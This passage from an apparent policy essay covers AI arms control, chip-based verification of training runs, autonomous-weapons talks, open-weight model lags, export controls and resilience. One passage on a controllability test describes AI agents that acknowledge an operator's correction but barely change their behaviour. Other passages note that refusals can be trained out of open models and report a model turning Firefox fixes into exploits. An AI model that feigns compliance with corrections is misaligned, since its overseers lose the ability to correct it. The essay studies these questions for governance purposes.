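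An AI agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty might allow a few states to build the most capable systems under inspection, while the others agreed not to build them in return for access to the benefits. The excluded states would resent this, as many non-nuclear states resent the slow pace of disarmament. The agreement would also place the weakest limits on the states with the most advanced military AI, just as the nuclear treaty doesn't require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognises to accept inspections of their weapons programmes.

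### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, applies the same ban to every member. It prohibits making or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful or protective purposes. Defining the ban by purpose still lets researchers grow a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, and it extends the ban to organisms that nobody had thought of in 1975.

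The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia, the United States and three others each have a veto. The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. In the 1970s it set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the truth only in 1992. Many in the Soviet programme had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, and there were no inspections to show otherwise.

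The convention still had some effect, since no government now openly claims a right to biological weapons and few are suspected of having them. But in 2001, after six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft inspection system. It argued that inspectors would miss cheaters and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. AI developers and militaries could object to inspections on the same grounds.

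But a ban based on purpose can have inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 created an inspectorate, which by 2023 had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some chemical weapons. Declared stockpiles are much easier to check than hidden ones, as the IAEA had already learned in Iraq.

### What inspectors could check for AI

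AI resembles biology in that the same model can find software flaws for an attacker or a defender, and copying it takes minutes. Training a frontier model is more like enriching uranium, because it requires a large site, a lot of electricity and specialised equipment that few companies make.

Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to use this in 2023. AI chips would regularly record a compressed trace of the model they were training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the traces. They would need to examine only a sample of chips. Suppose a state has declared a million chips and secretly uses 2 percent of them for a forbidden training run. If inspectors check 200 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the 20,000 is

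1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup> ≈ 98%

But if the 20,000 chips are in a data centre that the state hasn't declared, the chance is zero. Shavit's scheme therefore also needs a register of who owns each advanced chip, starting at the factory. Export controls already make sellers track some of these chips, though for a different purpose.

It is much harder to check what a military does with a finished model.

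| What a state might promise | How others could check | How the state could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| **To build no data centre above an agreed size** | Satellite images, electricity use and chip sales | Spread the chips over many smaller sites |
| **To train no model above a compute threshold** | Records from the chips and repeated samples of training | Use chips that nobody has declared |
| **To let no weapon fire without human approval** | Inspection of the weapon and its software | Change the software after the inspectors leave |

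Campaigners against autonomous weapons want the last promise most, but it may be nearly impossible to verify, because a drone that waits for human approval looks exactly like one that doesn't. Inspectors could examine records of past attacks, but armies are unlikely to show these to an enemy, and a state could forge them.

Human approval may also mean little if the person can't effectively correct the system. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, argues that international discussions have largely agreed on human control as a principle but have not worked out how to achieve it with AI agents. One of Sahoo's proposed tests divides the change in an agent's behaviour after a correction by the change the operator intended. A ratio near zero means the agent has acknowledged the order but barely changed its behaviour. Nobody has shown that the test works in the field. But a commander would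 want to know whether an agent follows corrections even if no treaty required the test, so militaries could adopt such tests without trusting a rival.

### Where the talks stand

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane conventional weapons. The expert group there works by consensus, so any single country can block an agreement. Its latest mandate, which ran up to a review conference in November 2026, was to draft elements of an agreement without deciding whether the agreement would be binding. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but no treaty specifically limiting autonomous weapons is in force.

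The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, but its resolutions don't bind anyone. In 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted against a similar resolution the following year. Support has also shrunk at a separate series of summits on military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed non-binding principles in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

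In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This one-sentence agreement may be the most important so far, but it has no legal force, and neither country can check that the other complies.

### Whether restraint loses to a ruthless rival

Opponents of limits argue that a military with scruples will lose to one without them, leaving the world less safe and less free. Hegseth told his department in January to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism". The worked example of two racing developers partly supports him, since the careful developer usually lost.

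How far the argument holds depends on how much military advantage a country loses by accepting a particular limit. It loses very little by keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, because a country with missiles on submarines can retaliate after an attack and doesn't need a computer to decide within minutes. Each side is safer if it keeps humans in charge, whatever the other does, which is why Biden and Xi could agree on it without inspections.

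Biological weapons are a harder test because one side cheated. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest one in history. The United States lost no war as a result. It could give up biological weapons unilaterally because they weren't decisive. They are hard to aim and slow to act, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

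Autonomy in drones may be different. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage over one that needs a human's approval. An army that always required a human decision would lose more drones and perhaps more soldiers. Few commanders would accept that requirement unless they could verify that the enemy was following it too.

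Some caution helps an army to fight, though. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, highly automated American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied airmen. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thought Claude wasn't reliable enough. A military has its own reasons to listen to that argument, but technical progress will weaken it. Stafford and colleagues found in their model of a race between states that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can persuade both sides to deploy it.

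Competition with foreign rivals is a much weaker argument against Anthropic's other limit, which covers mass surveillance of Americans. Such surveillance might occasionally expose a spy, but it wouldn't help a drone get through Russian jamming or a ship survive a Chinese missile. Better AI also strengthens the objection to mass surveillance, because a government that can use it to analyse everyone's messages and movements needs the cooperation of fewer people who might refuse.

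## Whether dangerous capability will stay with a few organisations

Anthropic could set terms for the Pentagon because the Pentagon had no other way to get Claude. Nobody needs a supplier's permission to use a model with *open weights*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its users or stop them from training away its refusals. Liability, inspections and treaties assume that somebody can find the organisations with dangerous AI and there aren't too many of them. How long both stay true depends largely on how far open models trail closed ones and how quickly costs fall.

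### How far behind open models are

The usual way to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones is to take an open model's score, find the first closed model that did at least as well, and count the months between their releases. By this measure, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts the lag at 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.AI released in June 2026. Other tests give longer lags for the same model. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. UK AISI found its hacking abilities similar to those of a four-month-old model on narrow tasks and a seven-month-old model on long attacks against simulated networks.

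The latest measurement, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* from October 2026, put the best open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models at hacking. Epoch AI found a smaller lag on its general index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That lag averaged four months in the first part of 2026, slightly more than the three months Epoch AI had found in October 2025. But UK AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from between six and ten months to between four and seven. These results don't show a clear trend.

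Public benchmarks may overstate the capability of open models. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One possible reason is that developers can train on public questions.

The strongest recent open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which published the weights in early November (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). When Moonshot first offered the model in October, it scored 55 on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that by 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12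 points, and that it took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model. An open model is usually closest to the frontier on the day it comes out, so a lag measured then understates how far behind it will be for most of its life.

It is harder to tell how far behind two Western releases are. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December. It passed 65 percent of the tasks in Amazon's own coding test, against 85 percent for Opus 5.5, and did worse than K3.1 Pro on two other coding tests, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). It is therefore probably further behind than K3.1 Pro, at least in coding. In late October, the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. That is about a third as many as Kimi, but size alone is weak evidence of what a model can do.

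### When a dangerous ability becomes downloadable

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a general release. GPT-6 Astra followed in September. If the measured lags held, open models would match the two at roughly these dates:

| Measure of the lag | Lag | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Epoch AI, general ability** | 4 months | August 2026 | January 2027 |
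| **UK AISI, hacking** | 4–7 months | August–November 2026 | January–April 2027 |
| **Epoch AI, hacking** | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 | March–April 2027 |
| ***How far behind are open models*, private benchmarks** | 8–10 months | December 2026–February 2027 | May–July 2027 |

The third row is the best guide for hacking ability because it is the most recent and measures that skill. It suggests that defenders have about half a year between the release of a closed model and the release of an open equivalent.

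The estimate assumes that the average lag applies to the specific ability of concern. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen, and a large jump may take longer than average to match. The estimate also assumes that someone who builds an equivalent model will publish it. Theft could eliminate the lag, because a stolen copy is as capable as the original.

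Someone who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. A model with three trillion parameters needs a rack of expensive servers, though a criminal could rent them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. At that rate, a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could run on a home computer by about September 2027.

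### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Costs also determine how many organisations can build a dangerous model for themselves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today would take 10<sup>25</sup> in a little over two years, and the computation would cost a tenth as much even if chips got no cheaper.

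Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than a third of the computation used for the original GPT-4. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's general index, and GPT-4 scored 126. Grok 4, from July 2025, scored 147 and used perhaps 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, though Epoch labels that figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 is therefore below both the European and American compute thresholds, although it scored about the same as a model that exceeded them.

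Some of this saving may come from *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a more capable one. The computation counted for the new model doesn't include what went into the first. Developers that depend on distillation can catch up with a leader using less computation, but would find it harder to overtake it. The leader can also slow them by making its answers harder to collect.

Using a capable model is getting cheaper too. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 on an experiment with the browser Firefox. Its developers publish their code, including security fixes that users have not yet received, so an attacker can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. None of the thresholds in the three state laws would apply to someone who did this with a downloaded copy of the model.

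### How export controls target both items and buyers

Training capable models still requires large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies make. Export controls rely on that bottleneck to limit who can build such models. They target both systems and actors, because the rules list controlled items by their technical features and also restrict particular buyers, including companies on the US government's Entity List.

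A January 2026 rule from BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, set conditions on both the chips and their users. For chips below set limits on processing performance and memory speed, such as Nvidia's H200, it replaced a presumption of refusing sales to China with case-by-case review. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that the exporter also had to confirm that no banned user would get access to the chips, even remotely.

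A list of named companies misses those not yet added, so the United States also requires licences for advanced chips sold to any company with its headquarters or parent company in China, wherever the chips go. But Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that Chinese developers could still legally rent Nvidia chips in other countries, because the chips stayed with their foreign owner.

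The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this gap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already provided such computing power have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, with an exception for American companies.

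"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that roughly multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each. An H200 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H200s. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second each, they would need about seven months to match the computation used to train Kimi K2.5, last winter's best open model. The limit is low enough to hinder a company at the frontier, but a developer willing to wait that long could still train such a model without exceeding it. Spreading the work over several data centres wouldn't necessarily keep a developer under the limit, because the rule adds together those that are networked to operate as one.

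Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A developer's newest model is three months old on average if it releases one every six months, and six months old if it releases one every twelve. Losing that computing power might therefore add about three months to Moonshot's average lag.

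The rule would affect open models overall less if other developers filled the gap, and it doesn't stop Amazon or Mistral from publishing weights. Chinese companies can also adapt. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which one source attributed partly to better safeguards against distillation. It instead released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that Z.AI says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

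The same rule formally repealed the 2025 framework for controlling exports of model weights, which the government had already said it would not enforce. US export policy now concentrates on chips and the companies that use them, and does not restrict the finished models.

### Whether to restrict open weights

The most direct way to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities is to stop developers from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

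Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July. Open models also let researchers study AI without a developer's permission. They prevent a few companies from deciding who may use AI, which matters to anyone who shares Kemp's worry about concentrated power.

Delangue's example shows that open models help defenders, but it doesn't show that publishing every model helps them more than it helps attackers. A developer could give defenders early access to a capable model and publish the weights months later, once the defenders had used it to fix their software. Anthropic took the first step with Mythos Preview by giving defenders early access. Delaying publication of only the most dangerous models would temporarily give up some of the benefits of openness.

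Developers can also try to publish a model without its dangerous abilities. Moonshot voluntarily removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81 percent of the tasks, while a version trained with that material solved 90.5 percent. The released model was still far better at hacking than the older Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3 percent. A rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so Moonshot's restraint did little to limit what attackers could do.

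Removing training data may work better for biology than for cybersecurity. Knowledge about pathogens is fairly separate from the rest of what a model learns, whereas finding software flaws draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered texts relevant to biological weapons out of the data they used to train small models. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training meant to teach them the missing knowledge, and their general abilities hardly suffered. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information given to it, for instance through a web search.

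A restriction also needs a government that can enforce it. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, and an American ban on publishing weights wouldn't apply to Z.AI or Moonshot. It would apply to Ergo, but attackers could get the same help from other models, as with Fable in June. A national ban matters most when a domestic developer is about to publish a model with an ability that no open model has yet. A rule limited to that case would have much smaller drawbacks than a general one, but officials would have to extend their current review to open models.

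Such a rule could still fail if China didn't adopt a similar one. China has reason to, because its hospitals and banks are exposed to the same attacks. Moonshot's decision to cut its training data also suggests that at least one Chinese developer takes the problem seriously.

### Resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is the ability to withstand and recover from an attack or accident, whoever or whatever caused it. A year earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that restricting AI to a few organisations is hard to enforce and makes society depend on a few points of failure. They wanted most protection against misuse to come downstream of the model, where an email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent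 message no matter which model wrote it.

Strengthening society's defences is an alternative to targeting actors or systems, and the only one of the three approaches that doesn't become weaker as AI spreads. Companies that synthesise DNA can screen every order for dangerous sequences without knowing which customers used an AI system. A power company that can run its grid by hand is safer from hackers, terrorists and its own mistakes.

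Resilience also has limits. No one is responsible for it as a whole, so each hospital and water company decides how much to spend on it. They face the same externality as AI developers, but there are thousands of them and they have less money. Some attacks are also much cheaper to launch than to withstand. The first Covid vaccine took about eleven months to develop after the virus's genome was published, and millions died even after it was available. Resilience against a loss of control is even harder to plan, because a capable enough system could adapt to the defences.

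Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that regulating large developers won't be enough if dangerous capability spreads widely, but they think it would still be needed. The measured lag supports them so far, because new abilities have mostly appeared first at a few large companies, where a regulator can find out about them months before everyone else has them. That argument would fail if small developers began to reach new abilities first.

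### Using the lead time

Half a year's warning helps only if people use it. The WannaCry computer worm shows how easily they can waste a warning. The US National Security Agency had built a tool that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft published a free fix in March 2017, hackers leaked the tool in April, and in May others used it to spread WannaCry around the world. The worm disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts in England. The infected organisations were using versions of Windows that they hadn't updated or that Microsoft no longer fully supported.

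Requiring frontier developers to report a dangerous ability when their staff first find it could give defenders more time and help them decide what to prepare for. The government could warn software makers before the model came out, which would add the months of internal use to the lead time. Software makers could then use the model to find flaws in widely used programs. They would also have to deliver fixes faster, because GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked after a fix was published but before it was sent to users. A warning alone won't give hospitals and utilities the money and staff they may need to install updates.

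In biology, companies that make DNA could add newly worrying sequences to their screening within weeks, but they would first need a legal duty to screen, and laws usually take longer than six months to pass. Governments would therefore have to pass screening laws before a frontier model showed the ability that made them urgent.

Slowing the frontier would delay new dangers but could shorten this lead time, leaving defenders less warning between a closed model and its open equivalent. If the leading companies paused for three months while an open developer six months behind kept working, the gap would shrink to three months. It would shrink less if followers relied on distillation, since they would soon run out of better models to copy. Chip controls that slow followers lengthen the warning. A government that wants the leaders to pause therefore has more reason to restrict followers' access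 to chips, and to spend the extra months on defences that will still work when those followers catch up.
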